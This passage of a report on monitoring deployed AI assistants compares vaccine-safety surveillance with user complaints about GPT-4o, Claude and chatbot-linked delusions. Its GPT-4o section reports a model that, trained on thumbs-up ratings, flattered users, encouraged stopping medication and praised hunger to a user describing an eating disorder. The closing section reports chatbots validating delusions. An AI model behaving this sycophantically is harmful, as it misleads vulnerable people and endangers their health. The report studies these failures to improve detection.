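This result depends partly on hindsight. Dai and colleagues picked the therapy topic by hand, knowing that it would matter. An alert about posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have come at about the same time, but they concede that perhaps nobody would have thought it important. The result also depends heavily on the topic list. With the list from early 2023, which already included a topic about ChatGPT as a therapist, the test never raised an alert, apparently because the topic fitted later posts poorly. Like the original Google Flu Trends model, the topic was based on how people expressed themselves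 in an earlier period.

*Large Language Lovers* (2026) compared posts about AI companions before and after GPT-5's release in August 2025, using the earlier trend as the baseline. Posts about model changes rose sharply right after the release, while people shared less creative work. A sudden change at a known date is easier to interpret than a slow rise, although other events that week could also have contributed.

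The r/ChatGPT baseline is a share of posts, and people post about what seems new or upsetting. In the week after GPT-5's release, emotional attachment or support appeared in at least 30.5% of the main types of complaint on r/ChatGPT, although OpenAI had reported that these topics made up less than 2% of ChatGPT messages. Dai and colleagues see the gap as a sign of how strongly the change affected these users. It could equally mean that attached users were much more likely to post.

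A topic's share can also rise because other topics fade. Posts about programming and basic questions became less common as people got used to ChatGPT. If a forum has 2 posts about therapy and 98 about other things, and the others fall to 48, therapy's share doubles from 2% to 4% even though the number of therapy posts hasn't changed. Counting the therapy posts would show whether they had increased, but finding out whether more people were using ChatGPT for therapy would require OpenAI's usage data.

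## Vaccine safety reporting: VAERS, v-safe and AusVaxSafety

Vaccine safety agencies look for harm caused by a product, so their work is a closer precedent for monitoring AI assistants than influenza tracking is. A clinical trial with 20,000 vaccinated people will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 50,000, so agencies keep collecting reports after a vaccine is in general use. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* uses VAERS, the main American system, as a working example of how public reports about AI could lead to action.

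### Three ways to collect reports

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is a passive system that CDC and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have run since 1990. Patients, relatives, doctors and manufacturers can file reports. According to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, the law requires doctors and manufacturers to report certain events, and VAERS accepts every report, even when the vaccine is unlikely to have caused the event.

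CDC launched v-safe in December 2020 to follow up with people who received the new COVID-19 vaccines. Recipients registered on their smartphones and got text messages with links to short surveys, daily for the first week and then less often. Staff telephoned those who reported getting medical care. *v-safe after vaccination health checker* (Shimabukuro, 2023) reports 10.1 million participants by April 2023, 9.3 million of whom took part in the first year.

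The Australian system, AusVaxSafety, sends survey messages to people vaccinated at participating clinics, pharmacies and other sites. *Short-Term Active Safety Surveillance of the Spikevax and Nuvaxovid Priming Doses* describes how it worked for two COVID-19 vaccines. Some sites, including general practices and pharmacies, enrolled everyone automatically and let people opt out. Others required people to scan a QR code to join. The surveys went out three and eight days after vaccination.

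*Safety of mRNA vaccines administered during the initial 6 months* (Rosenblum, Gee and colleagues, 2022) compared the two American systems from December 2020 to June 2021. Americans received 298.8 million doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines in that period, and v-safe participants answered at least one survey within a week of vaccination for 12.4 million of those doses.

| | VAERS | v-safe | AusVaxSafety |
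|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asked | Nobody, but anyone may report | Vaccine recipients who registered | People vaccinated at participating sites |
| Response | Varies widely with the event | About 4% of all doses | 70% to 90% in similar systems for children |
| Denominator | Usually none | Participants who answered | People who answered |
| Delay | Until somebody files a report | A day to a week | Three to eight days |

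The range for AusVaxSafety comes from *SMS-Based Active Surveillance of Adverse Events following Immunization in Children*, which cites earlier systems for routine childhood vaccines. The paper's own system got answers from only 28% of families, perhaps because it asked for all the details in a single text message, while most earlier systems first asked only whether anything had happened.

Participation can also be lowest in the group most at risk of a serious side effect. Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider, invited its vaccinated patients in Southern California to report side effects by text message or online. *A Texting- and Internet-Based Self-Reporting System for Enhanced Vaccine Safety Surveillance* found that 8% of 2.1 million patients took part. The rate was 12.1% among people in their sixties and 0.9% among parents of 12- to 17-year-olds. Children of that age had the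 highest reported rate of myocarditis, the vaccines' best-known serious side effect.

Active follow-up also needs many participants to find rare harms. *Comparative Postmarket Safety Profile of Adjuvanted and High-Dose Influenza Vaccines* reports that AusVaxSafety collected data on more than 220,000 influenza vaccinations in 2018. In a group of that size, a side effect affecting one person in 1,000 would have appeared about 220 times, but one affecting one in 100,000 only about twice.

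### Underreporting and stimulated reporting

Because VAERS and v-safe covered the same vaccines, comparing them shows roughly how likely people were to report a symptom to VAERS. VAERS received 66,631 reports that mentioned headache, or about 223 per million doses. Participants in v-safe reported a headache in the week after 36% of doses. If other recipients had headaches as often, about one in 1,600 headaches were reported to VAERS.

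The gap is much smaller for serious events. Participants in v-safe reported about 317 hospitalizations per million doses in the first week, many of them no doubt coincidental, while VAERS received 90 serious reports per million doses. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a VAERS report can be serious for reasons other than hospitalization and can concern any period after vaccination. Even so, people were far more likely to report a hospital stay to VAERS than a headache. A monitor of AI assistants should also expect people to report a larger share of serious harms than of minor ones, so it could not use one correction factor for every harm.

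Publicity and new rules can also raise the number of reports, an effect known as stimulated reporting. CDC warns that when people hear about vaccine side effects, they may report any health problem that follows a vaccination. For COVID-19 vaccines, the government required providers to report every serious event, whether or not they thought the vaccine had caused it. Rosenblum and colleagues think this rule and greater public awareness contributed to the high number of reports. *Vaccine adverse event reporting system (VAERS)*, a review of 31 years of data, found that reporting had also increased during earlier pandemics, though by less.

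Payment could have a similar effect. On October 8, 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed paying doctors to report suspected vaccine injuries to VAERS. In CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, the physician Jake Scott argues that the payments will increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rise. He is right that counts from before and after the change would not be comparable. More complete reporting could still be useful if doctors then reported at a steady rate and somebody checked the reports.

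### Disproportionality analysis

Analysts usually do not know how many people received a vaccine, so they compare reports with other reports. Disproportionality analysis tests whether a problem makes up a larger share of the reports about one vaccine than of the reports about others. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d))

Here a is the number of reports of the problem after the vaccine of interest, and b is the number of other reports about that vaccine. The letters c and d stand for the same two numbers for the comparison vaccine. The non-serious reports counted by Rosenblum and colleagues are a real example.

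| | Redness at the injection site | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | 19,360 (a) | 143,617 (b) | 162,977 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 2,991 (c) | 147,495 (d) | 150,486 |

Redness appeared in 11.9% of the reports about Moderna's vaccine and 2.0% of those about Pfizer's, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 6.0. By a widely used rule, a PRR of at least 2 is a signal if there are at least three reports and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

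We can check how well the PRR did for COVID-19 vaccines because the US government counted the doses and v-safe surveys covered the same symptoms. Most products can't be checked this way.

| Moderna compared with Pfizer-BioNTech | Redness | Headache |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 6.0 | 0.99 |
| Ratio of reports per million doses | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| Ratio of rates in v-safe | 2.6 | 1.2 |

For redness, the PRR showed a difference in the same direction as v-safe but made it look more than twice as large. News stories about red, itchy arms after Moderna's vaccine may have prompted more reports. Another possible reason is that some of these rashes appeared more than a week after the injection, too late for the v-safe figures. Rosenblum and colleagues also caution that the people who received the two vaccines may have differed, so the v-safe ratios are an imperfect standard too.

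The PRR for headaches showed no difference, although v-safe participants reported them about 20% more often after Moderna's vaccine. VAERS also received more reports of other problems per dose of Moderna's vaccine, so headaches made up the same share of reports for both vaccines. A PRR therefore cannot detect a product that increases every harm by the same proportion. If a new AI model doubled the rate of every harm, and people reported each harm as readily as before, every PRR would stay at 1.

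The choice of comparison matters too. *Disentangling a Thorny Issue* used the reporting odds ratio, (a/b) / (c/d), to compare reports of myocarditis after mRNA vaccines with those after smallpox vaccines. This ratio is close to the PRR when the problem is rare. Smallpox vaccine is itself a known cause of myocarditis, so the result of 0.12 is less reassuring than it seems.

*Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, a study of a rare nerve disorder, counted a signal only if all four of its disproportionality methods detected it. This reduces false alarms due to chance, but the methods all use the same reports, so any bias from publicity would affect all four. None of them can show how common a harm is, because the same 19,360 reports could follow 20 million doses or 2 billion.

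### Observed and expected cases

If analysts know how many people received a vaccine, they can estimate how many cases would have occurred by coincidence:

expected cases = background incidence × people exposed × time window

VAERS received 208 reports of death per million vaccine doses given to people aged 90 or over. At least one in seven Americans of that age dies in an ordinary year, so about 2,700 in every million would die in any given week even without a vaccine (1,000,000 × 1/7 × 7/365). Some people close to death would not have been vaccinated, but coincidental deaths must still have far outnumbered the reports.

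A count above the expected number is a reason to investigate, but a count below it is not evidence of safety if people report only a small share of cases. If a vaccine causes harm only in the first week, counting cases over six weeks instead of one includes six times as many coincidental cases and no more cases that the vaccine caused. The same formula can estimate how many chatbot users would develop psychosis by coincidence, although chatbot use, unlike an injection, does not happen on a single date.

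### How myocarditis came to light

Clinicians first warned that mRNA vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. In *Myocardial infarction or myocarditis?*, doctors in Israel described six men with the condition after the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Their median age was 23, and five had become ill after the second dose. The US military found 23 cases after 2.8 million doses, more than expected among male service members after a second dose. Israel's Ministry of Health estimated that myocarditis or pericarditis, an inflammation of the tissue around the heart, had affected between one in 3,000 and one in 6,000 vaccinated men aged 16 to 24, according to *Myocarditis and Pericarditis Following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination*.

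By June 11, 2021, VAERS had received 1,226 reports of these conditions after about 296 million doses. An average that low, about four per million doses, could easily have escaped notice. But Gargano, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients*, found that the reports were concentrated among young men after the second dose, with a rate of 62.8 per million second doses among boys aged 12 to 17. CDC knew where to look because of the early reports, though a sequential test for harmed subgroups could have searched for such a group automatically.

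The group at highest risk had also become eligible late, and monitoring cannot find a harm before the people susceptible to it have used the product. *COVID-19 Vaccine Safety in Adolescents Aged 12–17 Years* (Hause, Gee and colleagues, 2021) notes that the FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds on May 10, 2021.

CDC physicians then checked whether 484 recent reports about people under 30 described real cases. By early July they had confirmed that 323 met the case definition, which required both symptoms and abnormal test results. Of these patients, 291 were male, 309 had been hospitalized, and none were known to have died. A later review, covering 354 million doses, confirmed 1,626 of 1,991 reports, a high positive predictive value for an open system. Physicians could confirm these cases because hospitals had test results for them to check.

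*Disentangling a Thorny Issue* gives the usual incidence of viral myocarditis as 1 to 10 cases per 100,000 people a year, or 0.2 to 1.9 per million a week. The table compares this range with VAERS reports of illness that began within seven days of a second dose.

| | Reports per million second doses | Observed ÷ expected, low background | Observed ÷ expected, high background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males 12–29 | 40.6 | 212 | 21 |
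| Females 12–29 | 4.2 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Males 30 and over | 2.4 | 13 | 1.3 |
| Females 30 and over | 1.0 | 5 | 0.5 |

No plausible error in the background rate could explain the excess among young men. Myocarditis is more common in young men than in most other people, but even if their background rate were twice the highest figure here, there would still have been ten times as many reports as expected. Among women aged 30 and over, the result depends entirely on which background rate is right.

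Publicity could still have led doctors to report more cases, so CDC also used the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD), which contains the electronic health records of about 12 million people. Analysts compared the risk of myocarditis in the week after vaccination with the risk 22 to 42 days after the second dose. The risk was higher in the first week, particularly among younger males after the second dose. Everyone in the comparison had been vaccinated, so differences between people who accept and refuse vaccines could not explain the result. The analysis did not depend on anyone deciding to file a report, although doctors who had read about myocarditis might have tested for it more often.

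A larger study, summarized in the American College of Cardiology's *Myocarditis and Pericarditis After the COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (2022), confirmed the pattern. It found 411 cases among 15 million vaccinated people, with the highest risk in men aged 18 to 25 after a second dose. In that group, the rate for Moderna's vaccine was 2.17 cases per 100,000 person-days, or about 150 per million people in a week. The VAERS rate for men aged 18 to 24, with both vaccines combined, was about 50 per million. VAERS had therefore identified the group at highest risk but probably missed many of the cases.

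CDC's advisers needed to know the size of the risk to weigh it against the benefits. They estimated that a million second doses given to males aged 12 to 29 would prevent 560 hospitalizations for COVID-19 over 120 days and cause 39 to 47 cases of myocarditis. They continued to recommend the vaccines on June 23, 2021, and the FDA added a warning about myocarditis.

### Febrile convulsions in Australia in 2010

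Passive reporting can be slow to reveal even a fairly common side effect, as Australia learned in 2010. Western Australia had offered free influenza vaccination to children under five since 2008. Soon after the 2010 program began, some children developed high fevers and convulsions within hours of receiving Fluvax, a vaccine made by the Australian company CSL. The state suspended the program on April 22, and the federal government stopped influenza vaccination of young children nationwide the next day.

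Later estimates put the rate of febrile convulsions at roughly 3 to 9 per 1,000 doses, when fewer than 1 per 1,000 was expected. Other brands of influenza vaccine did not cause the same problem. An individual doctor could easily have missed the pattern, because several percent of young children have a febrile convulsion at some point, usually because of an infection. The children also went to different clinics and emergency departments, and nobody promptly combined what the staff had seen.

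A modest active system would probably have detected the problem sooner. Suppose clinics had sent messages to the parents of 3,000 vaccinated children and 70% had replied. At a rate of 5 per 1,000, parents would have reported about 10 convulsions, compared with about 2 at a rate of 1 per 1,000. Most replies would have arrived within days. High fevers would have been more common than convulsions and might have given an even earlier warning.

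Government reviews afterward called for faster and better coordinated reporting. A general practice in Perth developed SmartVax, software that automatically texts patients after a vaccination, and health researchers in New South Wales developed a similar tool, Vaxtracker. AusVaxSafety began in 2014 by monitoring influenza vaccines in young children, and later used both tools for other vaccines and age groups. Its design suits the problem that led to it, a fairly common reaction that begins soon after an injection. It would work less well for a harm that takes months to develop, such as dependence on an AI assistant, unless the messages continued for much longer.

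### Raw reports as proof of harm

Anyone can search or download VAERS reports, but the public database contains neither the number of people vaccinated nor the background rate of each health problem, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System*. Some people have treated the number of reported deaths as the number of people killed by vaccines, but judging that claim requires both figures.

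Another mistake is to multiply death reports by an underreporting factor that applies to mild symptoms. VAERS received 4,496 reports of deaths after mRNA vaccination in the first six months. Multiplying them by 1,600, the rough factor for headaches, would give 7.2 million deaths, about twice the annual US total from all causes.

CDC's physicians reviewed the death reports individually and found no unusual pattern in the causes. This was limited reassurance, because they had a death certificate or autopsy report for only 18% of the cases. In more than half of the others, the cause was unknown or unclear. Better evidence came from the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD), where vaccinated people had no increased risk of dying from causes other than COVID-19.

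The agencies have also tried to prevent misuse of the data with explanations and disclaimers. The official VAERS data guide explains that a report confirms only that an event happened some time after vaccination. CDC acknowledges that the public data have still caused confusion. In May 2025, CDC and the FDA began to publish follow-up reports as well as first reports, and they had to warn users that the additional entries concerned events already in the database.

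Government officials have since used reports in much the same way. In a memo dated November 28, 2025, Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's top vaccine regulator, attributed the deaths of at least 10 children to COVID-19 vaccines. Frank Han objected in The Conversation that the memo relied on an unpublished review of VAERS reports and gave no evidence that the vaccines had caused the deaths. A VAERS report can lead to a convincing case if investigators have autopsy results and rule out other causes, but outsiders could not check whether the FDA had done this.

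The FDA's new software may make adverse event reports easier to misread. In March 2026, the agency launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a public platform that publishes reports in real time and is intended to replace VAERS and similar databases for other products. According to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, it was unclear how the agency would verify the reports. The Association of Immunization Managers warns in *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* that the search results omit important details about what happened to patients. A public monitor of AI assistants could reduce misreading by showing, next to each count, the level of use, the expected number of cases and the share of reports that reviewers had checked.

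### Testing a signal with a second system

VAERS has been most useful when its reports led to a study with a proper comparison group. In July 1999, CDC described 15 infants, all reported to VAERS, who had developed a bowel obstruction after receiving RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine. CDC did not treat the reports as proof, but it advised doctors to postpone further doses while it investigated. Studies that compared vaccinated and unvaccinated infants then showed that the risk was real, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

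A system with a denominator can also raise false alarms. In 2023, the VSD showed a possible increase in strokes among people over 65 who had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Officials looked for the same pattern in VAERS and in Medicare and Veterans Affairs records but did not find it, according to CIDRAP (2025).

Anyone can report an unexpected problem to VAERS, including one that no survey or database search was designed to find. The VSD, which uses linked health records, covers only about 3% of Americans, but its analysts know who was vaccinated and can count diagnoses whether or not anybody suspected the vaccine. For AI assistants, an open reporting system like VAERS would be much easier to build, because no public system links developers' data on how much people use their products to hospitals' records of diagnoses.

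## Users who noticed a changed assistant: GPT-4o and Claude in 2025

Users of AI assistants already report problems informally, by complaining online or pressing a feedback button. In 2025 their complaints twice pointed to faults that the developers' own tests had missed, and both times the developer later published an account of what had gone wrong. These accounts are the best available evidence for judging complaints about assistants. The companies have reputations to protect, but only they have the server records.

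### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. Users soon complained that ChatGPT had become extravagantly flattering. Some posted conversations in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication or agreed with conspiracy theories, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines praising hunger.

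According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched usage and user feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

A shorter post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the longer account, OpenAI trains its models to produce more of the answers that score well on several reward signals. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the combined changes in the update weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

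OpenAI's usual checks before release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favorable results.

Thumbs ratings are a form of passive reporting, and they are bad at detecting harms that feel pleasant at the time. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 70% of the ordinary answers they rate, and to 80% of answers that flatter them into a bad decision. If flattering answers grow from 1% to 5% of rated answers, approval rises from 70.1% to 70.5%, so a fivefold increase in harmful flattery would look like a slight improvement. Training on the ratings makes this worse, because the model learns to produce whatever raises them, which makes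 a high rating weaker evidence of a good answer.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Four months later, users complained that Anthropic's assistant, Claude, had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run its models. The first began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. The other two began on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused syntax errors in code. The other, caused by a bug in the software that prepares Anthropic's code for Google's chips, sometimes excluded the most probable next word.

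At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% on August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so some users could honestly report that nothing was wrong.

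According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025), the complaints had accumulated mainly since late August. By then, the first fault had affected 0.8% of requests for about three weeks without attracting much attention. It became conspicuous after it had grown twentyfold and two other faults had appeared. This suggests that informal complaints are a poor way to detect a fault that affects 1% of requests, although we can't tell which fault led to which complaint because the faults overlapped.

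The misrouting also affected some people much more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. Suppose every user sends 50 messages a day and 0.8% of messages go wrong. If the errors were scattered at random, about a third of users would get at least one bad answer each day, and most of them might ignore it. If all of a user's messages went wrong together, 0.8% of users would get 50 bad answers and everyone else would get none. The second pattern would produce a few very angry reports and many people who contradict them.

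Anthropic gives several reasons why it took so long to find the causes. Its evaluations did not reproduce the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation. Complaints jumped on August 29, but the company did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic.

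Other faults continued after Anthropic found one of them. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison quotes a notice in which Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours between August 25 and 28. When he posted the notice on August 30, the misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests was approaching its peak. Anthropic fixed the misrouting on September 4 and rolled back the last affected model on September 12. In *Model output quality* (2025), published on its status page, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped engineers isolate the faults.

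### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations, but a similar problem occurred the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the programming tool, none of which altered the underlying models.

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long delays had made the program appear frozen. On March 26, it tried to save computing costs by deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept losing track of why it had made earlier decisions. On April 16, an instruction to keep answers short made Claude's code worse. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, but the evaluations Anthropic had run before the release showed none.

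Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its employees had trouble reproducing the second fault, partly because an internal experiment and a change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it from them. The company says users made the fixes possible by sending feedback from inside the program or posting specific examples that engineers could reproduce. The in-product feedback was useful because the programmers using the product could tell that something had gone wrong, whereas ChatGPT users who were being flattered often could not.

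### Sudden, widespread and easy to show

The times from onset to repair varied widely.

| Fault | Began | Company acted | Days | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flattery | April 24, 2025 | April 28 | 4 | GPT-4o users across ChatGPT |
| Claude: misrouted requests | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% |
| Claude: stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 | Some requests to three models |
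| Claude Code: less reasoning | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 | Users who kept the default |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 | Sessions resumed after an idle hour |
| Claude Code: short answers | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 | Users of three models |

These intervals only roughly measure how quickly users detected a problem. Anthropic had lowered the reasoning default on purpose and reversed that decision only after a month of complaints. Its engineers found the fault with short answers quickly because they were already looking for faults.

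GPT-4o's flattery was easy for users to notice and publicize. It appeared over two days, so users could compare ChatGPT with the version they remembered from earlier in the week. It affected people whatever they used ChatGPT for. A screenshot was enough to show it, and many screenshots were funny or alarming. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* argues that social media is suited to detecting problems of this kind but will miss serious flaws that affect few people or make dull posts. It also notes that some users deliberately provoked the worst replies. Their posts showed that ChatGPT could behave this way, but not how often it did.

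When hardly anyone reports faults, a fault may go unnoticed unless it affects many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 100,000 affected users posted a complaint, a fault that affected everyone would produce 5,000 complaints, and one that affected 50,000 users would produce an average of 0.5.

A slow change is difficult to notice even if it affects everyone. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. If GPT-4o had become just as flattering gradually over those five updates, no single week would have stood out, and users would have had to compare it with a distant memory. Delusions linked to long chatbot use are even harder to detect this way, because they develop gradually and in few people.

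These incidents also cannot show what share of faults users detect. They are known because users complained loudly enough for the company to investigate and publish the result, so any fault that nobody noticed would be missing.

### Complaints when nothing has changed

Users also report declines that companies cannot confirm. In August 2024, many Reddit users agreed with a post claiming that Claude had been "dumbed down" (The Decoder, *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*). Anthropic replied, in a statement quoted by Willison (2024), that an initial investigation had found no widespread problem and that it had not changed the model or the systems running it. The complaints may well have been mistaken, but the company's evaluations missed three real faults a year later, so the 2024 finding is weaker evidence than it seemed at the time.

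OpenAI investigated more thoroughly when users complained about Codex, its programming agent, in autumn 2025. The company's usage figures showed no obvious problem, but it assigned a team to the question full time, made all employees use the public version, and improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the exact hardware involved. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

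In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that the team found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made Codex switch languages in mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also connected more outside tools, and more of their sessions had become so long that Codex had to replace the earlier conversation with a summary, which lowered its performance each time. These changes in use could have made users' experience worse even if the model had stayed the same. A monitor that recorded only the model's name and the user's verdict would have attributed the decline to the model.

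Users' expectations can change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured this with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Visitors choose the better answer, call it a tie or vote that both are bad. The study used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed, either because the developer had published a fixed version or because anyone could download the model.

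Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both years, this share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, so people still preferred the same answers but more often found neither good enough.

The rise remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, so harder questions alone are unlikely to explain it. It also appeared among individual voters over time, at 1.90 points a month, so changes in who voted cannot fully explain it either. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The most likely explanation is that better models had raised people's standards, but the data cannot distinguish higher standards from closer reading of the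 answers. The researchers identified voters by internet address, so some "voters" may have been several people.

Users' rising standards can explain complaints that grow over many months more easily than a jump within days, such as the one on August 29, 2025. The speed of a rise therefore helps identify its cause, though a viral post can also produce a sudden jump.

The normal level of complaint also differs between companies. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, classified Reddit posts about AI models from October 2022 to December 2025 and found 38% negative and 20% positive. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. For Anthropic, it fell from 49% to 27% in the two years to late 2025, a period that included the three faults of summer 2025. By the end of 2025, a week with 40% negative posts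 would have been better than usual for OpenAI but worse than usual for Anthropic. Each assistant therefore needs its own baseline, as each region of the United States does for influenza, and that baseline changes over time.

### Asking the same questions every day

A fixed test can check complaints without relying on anyone's memory. Somebody sends the same questions to an assistant every day and scores the answers by the same rule, so rising expectations cannot affect the result. But detecting a small change takes many attempts. If a tracker runs 50 programming tasks a day and the model normally solves 60%, the daily score will usually fall anywhere between about 46% and 74% by chance alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of three percentage points, the tracker would need about 4,200 attempts before the change and as many after it, or 12 weeks of each. Repeating identical tasks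 reduces the noise somewhat, but the tracker would still miss a fault that lasts four days.

One public tracker, Daily-Bench, tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) by assigning a probability to every candidate, and some companies let programmers see the probabilities of the most likely candidates. Every hour, the researchers sent the letter "x", requested one token in reply, and recorded these probabilities. The probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the averages from one 24-hour period with those from the next.

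In laboratory tests, the method could detect the change from training a model on one additional example. A year of hourly checks would cost about $0.14 per model, compared with $332 for repeating a short algebra test. Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers and identified 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved models that anyone can download and that different companies run on their own servers. None involved OpenAI's 19 services. None of the providers they contacted gave details of a change, so the researchers could not check how many of the 37 were real.

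This method shows that something has changed but not whether the answers got better or worse. It also works only where a company discloses the probabilities, which 23% of the services the researchers tested did. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only ordinary replies. This alternative compares answers to a fixed set of prompts over time and accumulates evidence of a change using the same kind of statistics as the betting test on r/ChatGPT.

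Either method would have missed some of the faults in the table. Both send requests through the companies' interfaces for programmers (APIs), which Anthropic's 2026 changes to Claude Code did not affect. In August 2025, while the misrouted share was 0.8%, a tracker sending 24 requests a day would have had one misrouted about every five days, too few to change its daily average much. A public tracker therefore needs to test the product people use, from several accounts and places.

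If complaints rise and the results of a fixed test change on the same day, the model or product has probably changed. If complaints rise but the test results stay level, users may have higher expectations or new habits, or there may be a fault the test doesn't cover. Asking people to rate an unchanged model alongside the current one can help separate these explanations. Suppose people who don't know which model they are rating reject 15% of answers from each at first, and later reject 25% of the current model's answers and 20% of the unchanged model's. Rising standards probably account for five points of the current model's ten-point increase, and the other five need another explanation. Chen and colleagues tested a correction of this kind, using votes on other unchanged models to estimate the change in standards. It reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

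Blind ratings have the same weakness as the thumbs-up button, because people might prefer the flattering answer. A better test for flattery would give the assistant the same bad plans every day and count how often it endorsed them. OpenAI began adding a test for flattery to its release checks after the rollback. An outside group might think of such a test only after reading the complaints, when the old model was no longer available. It could still compare the old and new models if it had already been saving the assistant's replies to a wide range of prompts, including some bad plans.

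## Reports of psychological harm from chatbots: the Human Line Project

People who develop delusions over months of private conversation with a chatbot may not think anything is wrong, so they are unlikely to complain as the users of GPT-4o did. The Human Line Project, a support group in Montreal, has collected accounts of such cases through its website. Etienne Brisson, who runs the group, had watched an uncle create an AI companion and come to believe it could love, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*.

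### The web form and its results

The group has one form for people who feel that a chatbot harmed their mental health and another for their relatives, partners and friends. The second form asks 13 questions, including which chatbot the person used, whether the person thought it was conscious, and how their behavior changed. It also lists harms to tick, from anxiety and isolation to arrest, divorce and death.

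In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 237 responses that the Human Line Project collected between August 7, 2025, and February 2, 2026. They discarded responses that were empty, duplicated or too vague, which left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. They discarded 31% of the first-hand responses but only 10% of the second-hand ones, so relatives and friends were more likely to send a usable report.

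Pairs of clinicians read the reports and marked each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements, and the published counts include only features marked as present.

The raters found delusions, or fixed beliefs held despite contrary evidence, in 102 of the 185 reports. In 50 of these, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme of the delusions, found in 47 reports, was that the AI was conscious. Of all 185 reports, 105 described social isolation, 39 a hospital admission and 31 the loss of a job. Four relatives or friends reported a death by suicide.

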